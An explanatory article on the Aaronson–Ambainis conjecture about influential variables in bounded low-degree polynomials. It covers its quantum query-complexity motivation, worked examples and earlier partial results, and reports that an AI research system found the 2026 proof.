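# The AI-Found Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture

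## What does the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture say?

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a statement in theoretical computer science about polynomials whose variables are bits. It matters mostly for quantum computing, where it limits how much faster a quantum computer can be on data with no special pattern. The conjecture is now a theorem. It had been open since 2008 when the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced on 6 November 2026, in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, that its AI research system had found a proof. Four days later, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder gave a shorter proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, which reuses one inequality from the first.

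### Queries

Much of what researchers know about the limits of quantum computers comes from a simplified setting called the query model. An algorithm must answer a yes-or-no question about an input of n bits stored in memory, such as whether it contains more 1s than 0s (the Majority function). Each read of the memory is called a query, and only queries count towards the algorithm's complexity. An algorithm can therefore make few queries and still run for a very long time, although Hamoudi (2025), in *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity*, notes that for most problems of interest the number of queries is a good guide to the difficulty.

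With a classical query, the algorithm reads the bit at a position it chooses. For example, to find the majority of three bits, it can read two and stop if they agree. If they differ, it has to read the third.

A single quantum query can act on many positions at once, because a quantum computer can hold them in a superposition, which is a weighted combination of them. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) describe this as "some sort of access" to several bits. The access is limited, because a measurement at the end returns only one outcome and the algorithm cannot simply read off every bit it queried. Superposition accounts for the whole difference between quantum and classical queries. Hamoudi explains that a quantum algorithm that had to look at one position at a time would need exactly as many queries as a classical algorithm that may make random choices.

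Since measurement outcomes are random, a quantum algorithm answers yes with some probability between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. This probability is a polynomial in the input bits, and its degree is low if the algorithm makes few queries.

### Polynomials in bits

Any rule that attaches a number to each n-bit string is a polynomial in the bits. To build it, take a string y and multiply together n factors, using xᵢ wherever y has a 1 and 1 − xᵢ wherever y has a 0. The product equals 1 at y and 0 at every other string. Multiply it by the number attached to y, do the same for all 2ⁿ strings, add everything up and expand. For Majority on three bits the result is

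x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃,

which equals 1 when two or three of the bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. No variable ever needs to appear squared, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, carries out the same construction with bits written as −1 and 1, and proves that each function has only one such polynomial.

The degree d of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms, so three-bit Majority has degree 3. In a low-degree polynomial, only small groups of bits act jointly. PSI compares the polynomial to a dial wired to on-off switches. Each group of at most d switches adds its own amount, positive or negative, to the reading when all the switches in the group are on. The polynomial is bounded if the reading stays between 0 and 1 for all 2ⁿ settings of the switches. Its values at other inputs, such as x₁ = 5, don't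 matter.

The conjecture also involves two averages over uniformly random inputs, where every bit is an independent fair coin flip and all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely. Write E for the average over these strings, and xⁱ for the string x with its ith bit flipped. The definitions, as Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, give them in their exposition of the proof, are:

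- Variance: Var[p] = E[(p(x) − E[p])²], the mean squared distance of p from its own average.
- Influence of variable i: Infᵢ[p] = E[(p(x) − p(xⁱ))²], the mean squared change in p when bit i flips.

A bounded polynomial has variance at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only if it equals 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half. For a yes-or-no function, the influence of a variable is the fraction of inputs on which flipping that bit changes the answer. O'Donnell interprets the bits as votes cast at random, so that a voter's influence is the chance that this voter decides the election.

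### A polynomial on four bits

PSI illustrates the definitions with the polynomial

p(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Its values run from 0.1 to 0.9, so it is bounded, and the term x₁x₂ gives it degree 2. The influences follow directly from the coefficients.

| Variable | Size of the change in p when the bit flips | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| x₄ | 0.5 always | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 0.2 if x₂ = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.02 |
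| x₂ | 0.2 if x₁ = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.02 |
| x₃ | 0.1 always | 0.01 |

For x₁, the squared change is 0.04 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.02.

The three non-constant terms use separate bits, so their variances add. A fair bit has variance 1/4, so 0.5x₄ contributes 0.0625 and 0.1x₃ contributes 0.0025. The product x₁x₂ equals 1 on a quarter of the inputs, so its variance is 3/16, and scaling by 0.2² makes its contribution 0.0075. The total is 0.0725, most of it from x₄.

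### The exact statement

Aaronson and Ambainis (2014), in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, conjectured that every bounded polynomial of low degree has a variable like x₄, unless the polynomial is nearly constant. In full:

> Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n variables, with 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 for every x in {0,1}ⁿ and Var[p] ≥ ε > 0. Then some variable i has Infᵢ[p] ≥ (ε/d)^O(1).

O(1) stands for a constant C that must be the same for every polynomial, degree, ε and n. *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Turturean, 2026), the paper behind PSI's announcement, shows that C = 7 is enough. For the four-bit polynomial, this only guarantees that the largest influence is at least about 8 × 10⁻¹¹, while its true value is 0.25, so the theorem isn't useful for estimating the influences of a particular small polynomial.

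The conjecture is valuable because its guarantee shrinks more slowly than the previously known bound as the degree d grows. Doubling d divides (ε/d)^C by the fixed factor 2^C. *Open Problems in Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) records the known bound alongside the conjecture. That bound has 2^d in place of d, so it shrinks by a fixed factor each time the degree increases by one.

That list, like much of the literature, writes bits as −1 and 1 and lets the polynomial range from −1 to 1, which doesn't change the conjecture in substance. Converting to this convention means replacing p by 1 − 2p and, in the definition of influence, halving the change in value before squaring it. The degree and all the influences stay the same, and the variance is multiplied by 4.

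### Why the number of variables must not matter

The bound depends on ε and d but not on n. This is the main point of the conjecture, because a bound that depends on n is easy to prove. The total influence is the sum of the influences of all the variables. The Poincaré inequality, a standard fact about functions of random bits, implies that the total influence is at least 4·Var[p]. The largest of n numbers is at least their average, so some variable has influence at least 4·Var[p]/n. *Hypercontractivity and its applications* (2011) states the same bound up to the constant. In PSI's example, the total influence is 0.30 and four times the variance is 0.29, so the Poincaré inequality is almost exact there.

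Now replace x₃ in that example by the average of a million new bits. The number of variables jumps from 4 to 1,000,003. The polynomial still has degree 2 and still runs from 0.1 to 0.9, its variance is still about 0.07, and x₄ still has influence 0.25. But the guarantee 4·Var[p]/n has collapsed from 0.0725 to about 0.0000003. A bound that depends only on variance and degree barely moves. (For a small number of variables the Poincaré bound can be the better of the two. It loses once n is large.)

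The application to quantum computing involves very large n. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, describes the relevant speedups as being for yes-or-no properties of exponentially many random bits. A guarantee of order 1/n is too weak to be useful for inputs of that length.

Without a condition on the degree, the bound must depend on n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that a yes-or-no function with variance not close to 0 always has a variable with influence of order at least (log n)/n, which improves on 1/n by only a logarithmic factor. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) explains that this result is sharp, because for some functions of this kind no variable has influence of a higher order.

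Aaronson and Ambainis include a short proof that a bounded polynomial of degree d has total influence at most d, however many variables it has. A bounded polynomial of degree 2 therefore has total influence between 4·Var[p] and 2. If this were spread evenly over a billion variables, each would have almost no influence. According to the conjecture, a bounded polynomial of low degree cannot spread its influence this thinly while keeping a substantial variance.

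### Dropping the conditions one at a time

The majority function shows why the bound must depend on the degree as well as the variance. When the number of bits n is odd, there are no ties, so exactly half of the inputs have more 1s than 0s and the variance is 1/4, the largest possible value. A given bit decides the outcome only if the other n − 1 bits split evenly, which happens with probability close to √(2/(πn)), or about 0.8/√n. Each influence is therefore about 0.08 with 101 bits and about 0.0008 with a million and one. As n grows, the influences tend to 0 while the variance stays at 1/4.

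Majority is consistent with the conjecture because its degree is high. Its n influences add up to about 0.8√n, and the total influence of a bounded polynomial is at most its degree d, so d must be at least that large. In fact, d equals n, because the expanded polynomial for Majority contains the product of all n bits with a nonzero coefficient. The size of that coefficient is the number of ways to choose (n − 1)/2 items from n − 1, which for n = 3 is the 2 in the formula above. With ε = 1/4 and d = n, the ratio ε/d is 1/(4n), and the influences of Majority are well above that.

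The average of n bits, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, has degree 1, the lowest possible for a non-constant polynomial, and it also has only tiny influences. Flipping one bit changes the average by 1/n, so every influence is 1/n². The variance is 1/(4n), which also shrinks as n grows, because the average of many coin flips is nearly always close to 1/2. For a hundred bits, the variance is 0.0025 and each influence is 0.0001. The influence guaranteed by the conjecture therefore has to fall as the variance falls. A fixed power of the variance is enough in this example, since each influence is 16 times the square of the variance.

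The conjecture needs the polynomial to be bounded. Without that condition, 1/2 + (x₁ + … + xₙ − n/2)/√n, a rescaled version of the average, would be a counterexample. It has degree 1 and variance 1/4 for every n, yet each of its influences is only 1/n. Its values run from 1/2 − √n/2 to 1/2 + √n/2, which goes outside the permitted range whenever n is more than 1.

For degree 1, a short calculation shows that boundedness always prevents this kind of trick. Turturean gives it for bits written as −1 and 1; with bits 0 and 1 it runs as follows. Let p = c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. The value of p is largest when xᵢ = 1 exactly where cᵢ is positive, and smallest at the opposite input. The gap between these two values is |c₁| + … + |cₙ|, so for a bounded polynomial this sum is at most 1. The influence of xᵢ is cᵢ², and the variance is a quarter of c₁² + … + cₙ². Let c be the largest of the numbers |cᵢ|.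 Then

4·Var[p] = c₁² + … + cₙ² ≤ c·(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|) ≤ c,

and the largest influence, c², is at least 16·Var[p]². The average of n bits meets this bound exactly.

The calculation fails at degree 2. It needs an input at which every term has the same sign, and when terms share variables, there may be no such input. The terms can then partly cancel at every input, so the polynomial can stay between 0 and 1 even though the absolute values of its coefficients sum to far more than 1.

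## Why does a statement about polynomials limit quantum computers?

The conjecture applies to quantum computers because a quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes is a bounded polynomial in the input bits. Beals, Buhrman and colleagues proved this in 1998 in *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, and showed that the polynomial has degree at most 2T if the algorithm makes T queries. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that, given the conjecture, a classical algorithm can estimate the probability by reading one influential bit after another.

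### From queries to degree

A quantum computer's memory is in a superposition of basis states, which are strings of 0s and 1s. Each basis state has a weight called its amplitude, which is a complex number. A measurement returns one basis state, and the probability of getting a particular one is the squared absolute value of its amplitude.

A quantum algorithm alternates between queries and other operations. The other operations don't depend on the input, and they are linear, so each new amplitude is a sum of old amplitudes multiplied by fixed numbers. Before the first query, the amplitudes are therefore constants, which are polynomials of degree 0 in the input bits.

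For a query, one part of each basis state holds a position i and another part holds a single bit b, which receives the answer. The query flips b if xᵢ = 1 and leaves it alone if xᵢ = 0. Take two basis states that differ only in b, with amplitude α for b = 0 and β for b = 1. If xᵢ = 1, the query swaps the two amplitudes. Beals and colleagues cover both cases with one formula, in which the new amplitudes are

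(1 − xᵢ)α + xᵢβ and xᵢα + (1 − xᵢ)β.

A query multiplies old amplitudes by at most one input bit, which raises their degree by at most one. Different basis states can hold different positions, so a single query can bring all n bits into the amplitudes, but no product of bits gains more than one factor. The operations between queries only add amplitudes with fixed weights, so they can't raise the degree. After T queries, every amplitude therefore has degree at most T.

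The probability of answering yes is the sum of the squared absolute values of the amplitudes for all basis states whose output bit is 1. Squaring doubles the degree to 2T.

Checking whether two bits, x₁ and x₂, differ is a small example. A classical algorithm has to read both bits, but a known quantum algorithm needs only one query. Its final amplitudes are x₂ − x₁ for yes and 1 − x₁ − x₂ for no, both of degree 1. The probability of yes is the square of x₂ − x₁, which simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ because x² = x for a bit. This equals 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Its degree is 2, the most that one query allows.

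The theorem easily gives lower bounds on the number of queries a quantum algorithm needs. If an algorithm is always right, its probability of answering yes equals the function it computes, so 2T must be at least the degree of that function. Majority on an odd number n of bits has degree n, so no quantum algorithm can compute it without error in fewer than n/2 queries.

Beals and colleagues also proved a limit for quantum algorithms that may err with probability up to 1/3. If such an algorithm uses T queries to answer a question defined for every n-bit string, then some classical algorithm answers it without error using at most a constant times T⁶ queries. An exponential reduction in queries therefore requires a promise, meaning a guarantee that the input has some special property.

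Their argument requires the algorithm to be reliable on every input. An algorithm designed for a promise problem may answer yes with any probability, such as 1/2, on inputs that break the promise. Its polynomial then need not be close to any yes-or-no function, so the sixth-power bound doesn't apply.

### The simulation conjecture

How strict does the promise have to be? Aaronson and Ambainis approached this through an older claim, which they describe as folklore and which Blanc and colleagues call the simulation conjecture:

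> Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries to an n-bit input. Then for all ε, δ > 0, some classical algorithm estimates the probability that the quantum algorithm answers yes to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of the 2ⁿ inputs. The classical algorithm makes at most a polynomial number of queries in T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

Here ε is the accuracy and δ is the share of inputs on which the classical algorithm may fail. The input length n does not appear in the bound.

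The claim would be false without δ. Aaronson and Ambainis show this with a variant of Simon's problem. The answer is yes for strings that encode a function taking each value at exactly two points, always separated by the same hidden shift, and no for strings that differ from every such encoding in at least a tenth of their positions. A quantum algorithm needs on the order of log n queries to tell the two kinds apart, and a classical algorithm needs at least on the order of √n/log n.

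The promise here excludes only an exponentially small fraction of all strings. But the strings with answer yes are just as rare, so a classical algorithm that always answers no, without reading any of the input, is right on almost every string.

This example suggested another version of the simulation conjecture. Suppose that a quantum algorithm solves a problem with T queries, and that at least a fraction c of all strings satisfy the promise. The conjecture is that a classical algorithm can then solve the problem on all but a fraction α of those strings, with a number of queries polynomial in T, 1/α and 1/c. Aaronson and Ambainis proved that the two versions are equivalent.

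One direction has a short proof. On an input that satisfies the promise, the quantum algorithm answers yes with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. An estimate of this probability with error at most 1/7 is enough to tell which. If the estimates fail on at most a fraction αc of all strings, they fail on at most a fraction α of those that satisfy the promise.

The proof of the converse divides the range from 0 to 1 into k equal steps. For each step, the problem is to decide whether the quantum algorithm's probability lies below or above that step, given a promise that it isn't inside. Each input breaks this promise for at most one step. In every problem except possibly one, at least a quarter of all inputs satisfy the promise. Together, classical algorithms for these problems locate the probability to within three steps, even if two of their answers are wrong.

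### Querying the most influential bit

The classical algorithm that Aaronson and Ambainis use to derive the simulation conjecture from their own starts with a complete description of the quantum algorithm. It can therefore work out the polynomial p, along with its variance and influences, without making any queries. The only thing it doesn't know is the input x. It proceeds as follows:

1. If the variance of the current polynomial is at most ε²δ/2, stop and output the polynomial's average.
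2. Otherwise, query the variable with the largest influence.
3. Substitute the answer into the polynomial, which leaves a polynomial in one variable fewer, and return to step 1.

Fixing a bit can't raise the degree or push the values outside the range from 0 to 1. The conjecture therefore still applies after every query, so there is an influential variable to read until the variance is small.

Once the variance is at most ε²δ/2, the average is a good estimate. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that it is off by more than ε is at most the variance divided by ε², which is at most δ/2.

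It remains to show that the algorithm stops soon. The proof measures progress by the total influence, because the variance is awkward to use for this. The total influence never exceeds the degree d, so it is at most 2T at the start. We can write the bits as −1 and 1 and let the polynomial range from −1 to 1 without changing the influences. The squares of the polynomial's coefficients then add up to its mean squared value, which is at most 1. The influence of a variable is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain it. Adding up all the influences therefore counts each squared coefficient once for every variable in its term, which is at most d times.

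Each query reduces the total influence by exactly the influence of the queried variable, on average over the two possible answers. The answer fixes the queried variable, so its influence no longer counts toward the total. The influence of every other variable stays the same on average. It is an average over all inputs, half of which have a 0 in the queried position and half a 1, so it equals the average of that variable's influences in the two polynomials that the two answers produce.

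The total influence starts at no more than 2T, can never become negative, and falls by at least a fixed amount w per query on average. The algorithm therefore makes at most 2T/w queries on average. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction δ/2 of the inputs need more than 4T/(δw) queries, and the algorithm can give up on those. Including the inputs on which the polynomial's average is a bad estimate, the algorithm fails on at most a fraction δ of all inputs.

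The conjecture affects the query limit through the size of w. The Poincaré bound from the previous section, 4·Var[p]/n, would give a limit of 2Tn/(ε²δ²) queries, which is more than the n queries needed to read the whole input. A bound on influence that shrinks exponentially with the degree removes the dependence on n, but makes the number of queries exponential in T. The conjecture's bound, a fixed power of the ratio of variance to degree, makes the number polynomial in T.

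The simulation needs the conjecture to hold only for polynomials that come from quantum algorithms. Aaronson and Ambainis pointed out that a technique tailored to those polynomials might settle the quantum question without proving the conjecture for all bounded polynomials.

### The four-bit example

The polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, which PSI uses to illustrate influence, is the probability that a simple randomised algorithm answers yes. With probability 0.5 the algorithm reads x₄ and answers with that bit. With probability 0.2 it reads x₁ and x₂ and answers yes if both are 1, and with probability 0.1 it reads x₃ and answers with that bit. Otherwise it reads nothing and answers yes or no with equal probability. A quantum algorithm can follow the same procedure.

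To estimate this probability for an unknown input, the classical algorithm first queries x₄, whose influence is 0.25. Suppose the answer is 1. The table shows the polynomial before and after this query, and after a further query to x₁.

| Bits read so far | Remaining polynomial | Variance | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ | 0.0725 | 0.30 |
| x₄ = 1 | 0.6 + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
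| x₄ = 1, x₁ = 0 | 0.6 + 0.1x₃ | 0.0025 | 0.01 |
| x₄ = 1, x₁ = 1 | 0.6 + 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

Reading x₄ cuts the variance from 0.0725 to 0.01. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the threshold ε²δ/2 is 0.01, so the algorithm stops after this one query and outputs the average of the remaining polynomial, 0.7. The true value is between 0.6 and 0.9, so the error is never more than 0.2. (If x₄ is 0, everything is lower by 0.5 and the output is 0.2.)

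With ε = δ = 0.1, the threshold is only 0.0005, so the algorithm has to go on. The variables x₁ and x₂ now tie for the largest influence, 0.02. If the algorithm reads x₁ and finds a 0, x₂ no longer matters and it needs only x₃. If it finds a 1, it has to read both other bits. Finding a 1 also raises the variance from 0.01 to 0.0125 and leaves the total influence at 0.05. Averaged over the two answers, though, the total influence falls from 0.05 to 0.03, a drop equal to the influence of x₁. This is why the proof bounds the average number of queries first and deals with unlucky inputs afterwards.

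### The cost of the simulation

The exponent 7 from PSI's paper makes the cost explicit. While the algorithm is running, the variance is more than ε²δ/2 and the degree is at most 2T, so the largest influence is at least w = (ε²δ/(4T))⁷. Substituting this into 4T/(δw) gives a limit of

(4T)⁸ · ε⁻¹⁴ · δ⁻⁸

classical queries. For a quantum algorithm that makes 10 queries, with ε = δ = 0.1, the three factors are about 6.6 · 10¹², 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, and the limit is about 6.6 · 10³⁴.

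Nobody could run a simulation of that size. Reading the whole input takes n queries, so the limit is useful only if the input has more than 6.6 · 10³⁴ bits, roughly the length of a complete table of values for a yes-or-no function of 116 bits. The number is this large partly because the theorem is rounded to a single exponent. A sharper bound in the same paper, with separate powers of variance and degree, reduces it to about 2 · 10²¹. Even then, the classical algorithm would have to find the influences of a polynomial with an enormous number of terms, and the query model doesn't count that work.

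The simulation conjecture depends on how fast the limit grows with T. Doubling T multiplies the limit by 2⁸ = 256, however large T already is. By contrast, a limit of 2^T would grow by a factor of 1,024 between T = 10 and T = 20, and about a million between T = 20 and T = 40.

In the variant of Simon's problem, the quantum algorithm needs about log n queries, while every classical algorithm that works on all permitted inputs needs nearly √n. For fixed ε and δ, the simulation replaces log n quantum queries with at most a constant times (log n)⁸ classical ones, which is far fewer than √n for large n. A gap like this can therefore occur only on a small fraction of inputs.

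## What had been tried between 2008 and October 2026?

By October 2026, mathematicians had proved the conjecture for yes-or-no functions and for several narrow classes of polynomials. For bounded polynomials in general, the best known bound still shrank exponentially as the degree grew, and it followed from a theorem older than the conjecture. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a complete proof in 2019 but withdrew it less than a month later.

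### How old is the conjecture?

The simulation conjecture came first. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson dates his work on it to around 1999, when he tried unsuccessfully to answer a question of Fortnow and Rogers about random oracles. He included the problem in *Ten Semi-Grand Challenges for Quantum Computing Theory*, written in July 2005, where he asked whether some fast quantum query algorithm has no fast classical simulation that works for most inputs.

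Around 2008 Aaronson noticed that the answer would follow from a statement about influences in low-degree polynomials. PSI traces the conjecture to a lecture he gave that year at the Banff International Research Station in Canada. Meanwhile, Ambainis had made progress on a separate question about problems whose answer doesn't change when the input is reordered and relabeled. They wrote up both topics together, posting the first version on 5 November 2009 and publishing the journal version in 2014. Some authors therefore date the conjecture to the 2008 lecture and others to the 2009 paper, and Aaronson has used both years.

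The early versions defined influence as the mean absolute change in p when a bit flips, instead of the mean squared change. Artūrs Bačkurs found an error in the derivation of the quantum consequences, and Aaronson and Ambainis repaired it by switching to squares. The conjecture was unaffected because each kind of influence is at least a fixed power of the other. The mean squared change is at least the square of the mean absolute change, and since no change in a bounded polynomial is larger than 1, it is also at most the mean absolute change.

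Bačkurs and Mohammad Bavarian later showed that the original argument could also have worked. The argument required a bound on the sum, over all variables, of the mean absolute changes, and they proved a bound of order d³ log d. Filmus, Hatami, Keller and Lifshitz lowered the bound to d².

Aaronson considered the part about influences the weaker half of the paper, and reviewers had pointed out that it only reduced one unsolved problem to another. But specialists in the analysis of Boolean functions, including Ryan O'Donnell and Guy Kindler, took up the conjecture, and Terence Tao spent an hour or two on it during a visit by Aaronson. Aaronson writes that by 2026 some researchers and graduate students had organised their whole research programmes around it, and that some of them barely cared about quantum computing.

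### Yes-or-no functions

Aaronson and Ambainis had good reasons to believe their conjecture. Every Fourier analysis expert they asked was confident it was true, and two similar theorems already existed.

O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio had proved one of them in 2005. It is now called the OSSS inequality, after their initials. Let f be a yes-or-no function, and let D be the number of queries that the best error-free classical algorithm for f makes on its worst input. Then some variable has influence at least

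4·Var[f]/D.

The function f = x₁ meets this bound exactly, with variance 1/4, D = 1 and influence 1.

The inequality has a short proof. Two independent random inputs x and y have different answers with probability 2·Var[f]. We run the classical algorithm on x, then copy the bits it read into the same positions in y, one at a time, from the last position read to the first. After the final copy, the algorithm would read the same bits in the altered string as in x, so both have the same answer. If x and y had different answers, at least one of the copying steps must have changed the answer.

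Copying in reverse order keeps the altered string uniformly random at every stage, because the algorithm chose each position using only bits it had read earlier, and none of those are in the string yet. The copied bit differs from the old one half the time, so a copy at position i changes the answer with probability half the influence of variable i. There are at most D copies, so if w is the largest influence, then 2·Var[f] ≤ D·w/2, which is the OSSS inequality.

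Nisan and Szegedy had proved in the 1990s that D is at most a fixed power of the degree of f. Together, the two results imply the conjecture for every polynomial that takes only the values 0 and 1.

They don't cover the polynomials that come from quantum algorithms, whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, an algorithm can read one of n bits at random and output it. It makes a single query, and its probability of outputting 1 is the average of the bits, a polynomial of degree 1. A classical algorithm must read all n bits to compute this average exactly, so no power of the degree bounds D for polynomials with intermediate values. Rounding the values to 0 or 1 doesn't help, because the average then becomes Majority, which has degree n when n is odd.

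### The exponential bounds

The other theorem, by Dinur, Friedgut, Kindler and O'Donnell, applies to all bounded polynomials. They proved that a bounded polynomial of degree d is within mean squared error ε of one that depends on only 2^O(d)/ε² variables, however large n is.

An influential variable follows in a few steps. Suppose that p has variance ε, and apply the theorem with error ε/2. This gives a set J of at most 2^O(d)/ε² variables. Average p over all the variables outside J to get a function q of the variables in J. No function of those variables is closer to p than q, so the variance of q is at least ε/2. By the Poincaré inequality, the influences on q add up to at least 2ε. Averaging can't raise an influence, so the influences of the same variables on p also add up to at least 2ε. The largest is therefore at least 2ε divided by the number of variables in J, which is of order

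ε³/2^O(d).

Because of the exponential loss, the simulation needs 2^O(T) classical queries. Aaronson and Ambainis noted that the classical algorithm can read the same positions for every input. Even an exponential limit is far from obvious, since a quantum algorithm can solve some promise problems with a constant number of queries, while every classical algorithm for them needs a number of queries that grows as a fixed power of n.

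An approximation that must read the same positions on every input can need a number of variables exponential in the degree. The address function is an example. It has k address bits and 2^k data bits, and its value is the data bit whose number the address bits give in binary. Its degree is only k + 1, but any approximation that ignores half of the data bits lacks the selected bit on half of the inputs, so its mean squared error is at least 1/8. An algorithm that can choose each query based on earlier answers needs only k + 1 queries. With k = 20, it reads 21 bits out of more than a million. The address function is consistent with the conjecture because each address bit has influence 1/2, although each data bit has influence only 2⁻ᵏ.

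O'Donnell and Zhao in 2016, and Defant, Mastyło and Pérez in 2019, found new proofs of an exponential bound. PSI quotes the 2019 bound explicitly. For bits 0 and 1, it guarantees a variable with influence at least 16·Var[p]²/(d⁴e^(4d)). At the largest possible variance, 1/4, this is about 4 · 10⁻²² for degree 10 and 10⁻⁴⁰ for degree 20. The bound PSI proved, (ε/d)⁷, gives about 6 · 10⁻¹² and 5 · 10⁻¹⁴ for the same degrees.

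All these proofs stalled at the same place. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* that the proofs all rely on the hypercontractive inequality. It limits how strongly a low-degree polynomial can concentrate its size on a few inputs, but the limit weakens by a constant factor with each extra degree. The product of d bits shows that this loss does occur, since its average is 2^(−d) but its root-mean-square value is 2^(−d/2), which is larger by a factor of 2^(d/2). A proof of the conjecture needed another tool, or a way to use this one without the full loss.

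### First special cases

Ashley Montanaro proved the conjecture for one class of polynomials in 2012. His result, like most of the later ones, writes bits as −1 and 1. The variables form k separate blocks, every term is a product of one variable from each block, and all the coefficients have the same absolute value. An example with two blocks is

(x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ − x₂y₂)/2.

At every input, either y₁ + y₂ or y₁ − y₂ is 0, so the value is always −1 or 1. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2, so the terms must partly cancel at every input. The simple argument for degree 1 fails when terms cancel like this. The conjecture still holds here, because every variable has influence 1/2.

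O'Donnell and Zhao's paper also contains a reduction. They showed that it is enough to prove the conjecture for what they call one-block decoupled functions. These have two groups of variables, y and z, and each term contains exactly one variable from the first group. Such a function has the form

y₁q₁(z) + y₂q₂(z) + … + yₘqₘ(z).

When the z-variables are fixed, this is a polynomial of degree 1 in the y-variables. The argument for degree 1 then shows that |q₁(z)| + … + |qₘ(z)| is at most 1 for every z. If the same coefficient were the largest for most values of z, the rest of that argument would also apply, and the corresponding y-variable would be influential.

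The address function, with the data bits as y and the address bits as z, shows how every y-variable can have little influence. Each setting of the address bits makes a different coefficient equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0. The influential variables are in z, and a full proof would have to show that z contains such variables whenever its settings select different y-variables in this way.

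### The proof that failed

On 9 November 2019, Keller and Klein announced a proof of the full conjecture in a 19-page paper, *Quantum speedups need structure*. About a week later, before studying it in detail, Aaronson wrote on his blog that he expected the proof to hold up. The resulting classical simulation seemed to need on the order of T¹⁸ queries, which he thought others could greatly improve.

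On 20 November he added that he had now worked through the paper from start to finish, taking some standard facts on faith, and gave a summary of the argument:

1. Give random values to a random subset of the variables. This "random restriction" weakens the terms of high degree.
2. In what remains, find a small coalition, meaning a set of variables that can noticeably shift the function if they take the right values.
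3. Repeat this on functions of fewer and fewer variables. Throughout, keep track of the block sensitivity, which measures how much the function changes when separate groups of bits flip. Each coalition lowers an overall measure of it a little, and this can happen only on the order of d² times before the function is nearly constant.
4. The result is a classical algorithm whose number of queries is polynomial in d, 1/ε and log n. To remove log n, use the fact that the polynomial essentially depends on only 2^O(d) variables.

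The last step uses the theorem of Dinur and colleagues. The exponential number of variables is not a problem because the bound depends only on its logarithm, which is proportional to d.

Paata Ivanisvili then found a flaw in Lemma 5.3. Keller and Klein withdrew the paper on 2 December, writing that the flaw "collapses the entire argument". Aaronson had read the paper without noticing the problem. No corrected version followed.

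Random restrictions led to a partial result a few years later, when Sreejata Bhattacharya proved that if the variance of a bounded polynomial isn't too low, a non-negligible fraction of its random restrictions satisfy the conjecture. This doesn't prove that the original polynomial has an influential variable, because different restrictions can have different influential variables. In the address function, for example, fixing all the address bits gives one data bit influence 1, but which data bit depends on the address.

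In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proved a bound on fractional certificate complexity and proposed a way to derive the conjecture from it.

### Using more of the quantum algorithm

Other researchers looked for extra properties of the polynomials that quantum algorithms produce. Arunachalam, Briët and Palazuelos had found one in 2019, called complete boundedness. A polynomial with this property stays bounded even when its variables are replaced by matrices that never lengthen a vector. Quantum algorithms produce such polynomials because an amplitude comes from multiplying matrices, some for the queries and some for the operations between them, and none of these lengthens a vector.

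The condition is stricter than ordinary boundedness. The example (x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ − x₂y₂)/2 never exceeds 1 when the variables are numbers, but suitable matrices bring it up to √2. (Physicists know this gap from Bell inequalities, where it separates quantum from classical correlations.)

In 2022, Bansal, Sinha and de Wolf used the property to prove a result about completely bounded polynomials of degree d in which every term contains one variable from each of d blocks. If such a polynomial has constant variance, some variable has influence at least 1 divided by a fixed power of d. As Blanc and colleagues note, this covers k-fold Forrelation, a family of problems about how functions correlate with each other's Fourier transforms. These problems have some of the largest known quantum speedups. In 2024, Francisco Escudero Gutiérrez gave another proof and extended the method to a related class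 of polynomials without blocks, in which all terms have the same degree.

In September 2026, Escudero Gutiérrez, Saucedo and Palazuelos (2026) proved a much sharper inequality in *Optimal inequalities for completely bounded polynomials*. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries, each to a different block of the input, and let p be one of its amplitudes. Then the square roots of the influences on p add up to at most T. For T = 1, this means that the absolute values of p's coefficients add up to at most 1.

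An influential variable follows at once. With bits −1 and 1, every term of p contains T variables, so the total influence is T·Var[p]. If the largest influence is w, the total influence is also at most √w times the sum of the square roots, which is at most √w·T. Therefore

w ≥ Var[p]²,

whatever the degree. This is as strong as the bound for polynomials of degree 1.

An ordinary quantum algorithm can query the same part of the input more than once, and the simulation has to estimate a probability, not a single amplitude. The inequality therefore left the simulation conjecture open in general.

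### Algorithms with few rounds

In August 2026, two groups made progress on the simulation conjecture for parallel quantum algorithms, which make their queries in a limited number of rounds. All the queries in a round happen at once, so they can depend on answers from earlier rounds but not on each other. One round is already enough for Simon's problem, period finding and Forrelation. Before 2026, the conjecture was open even for one round.

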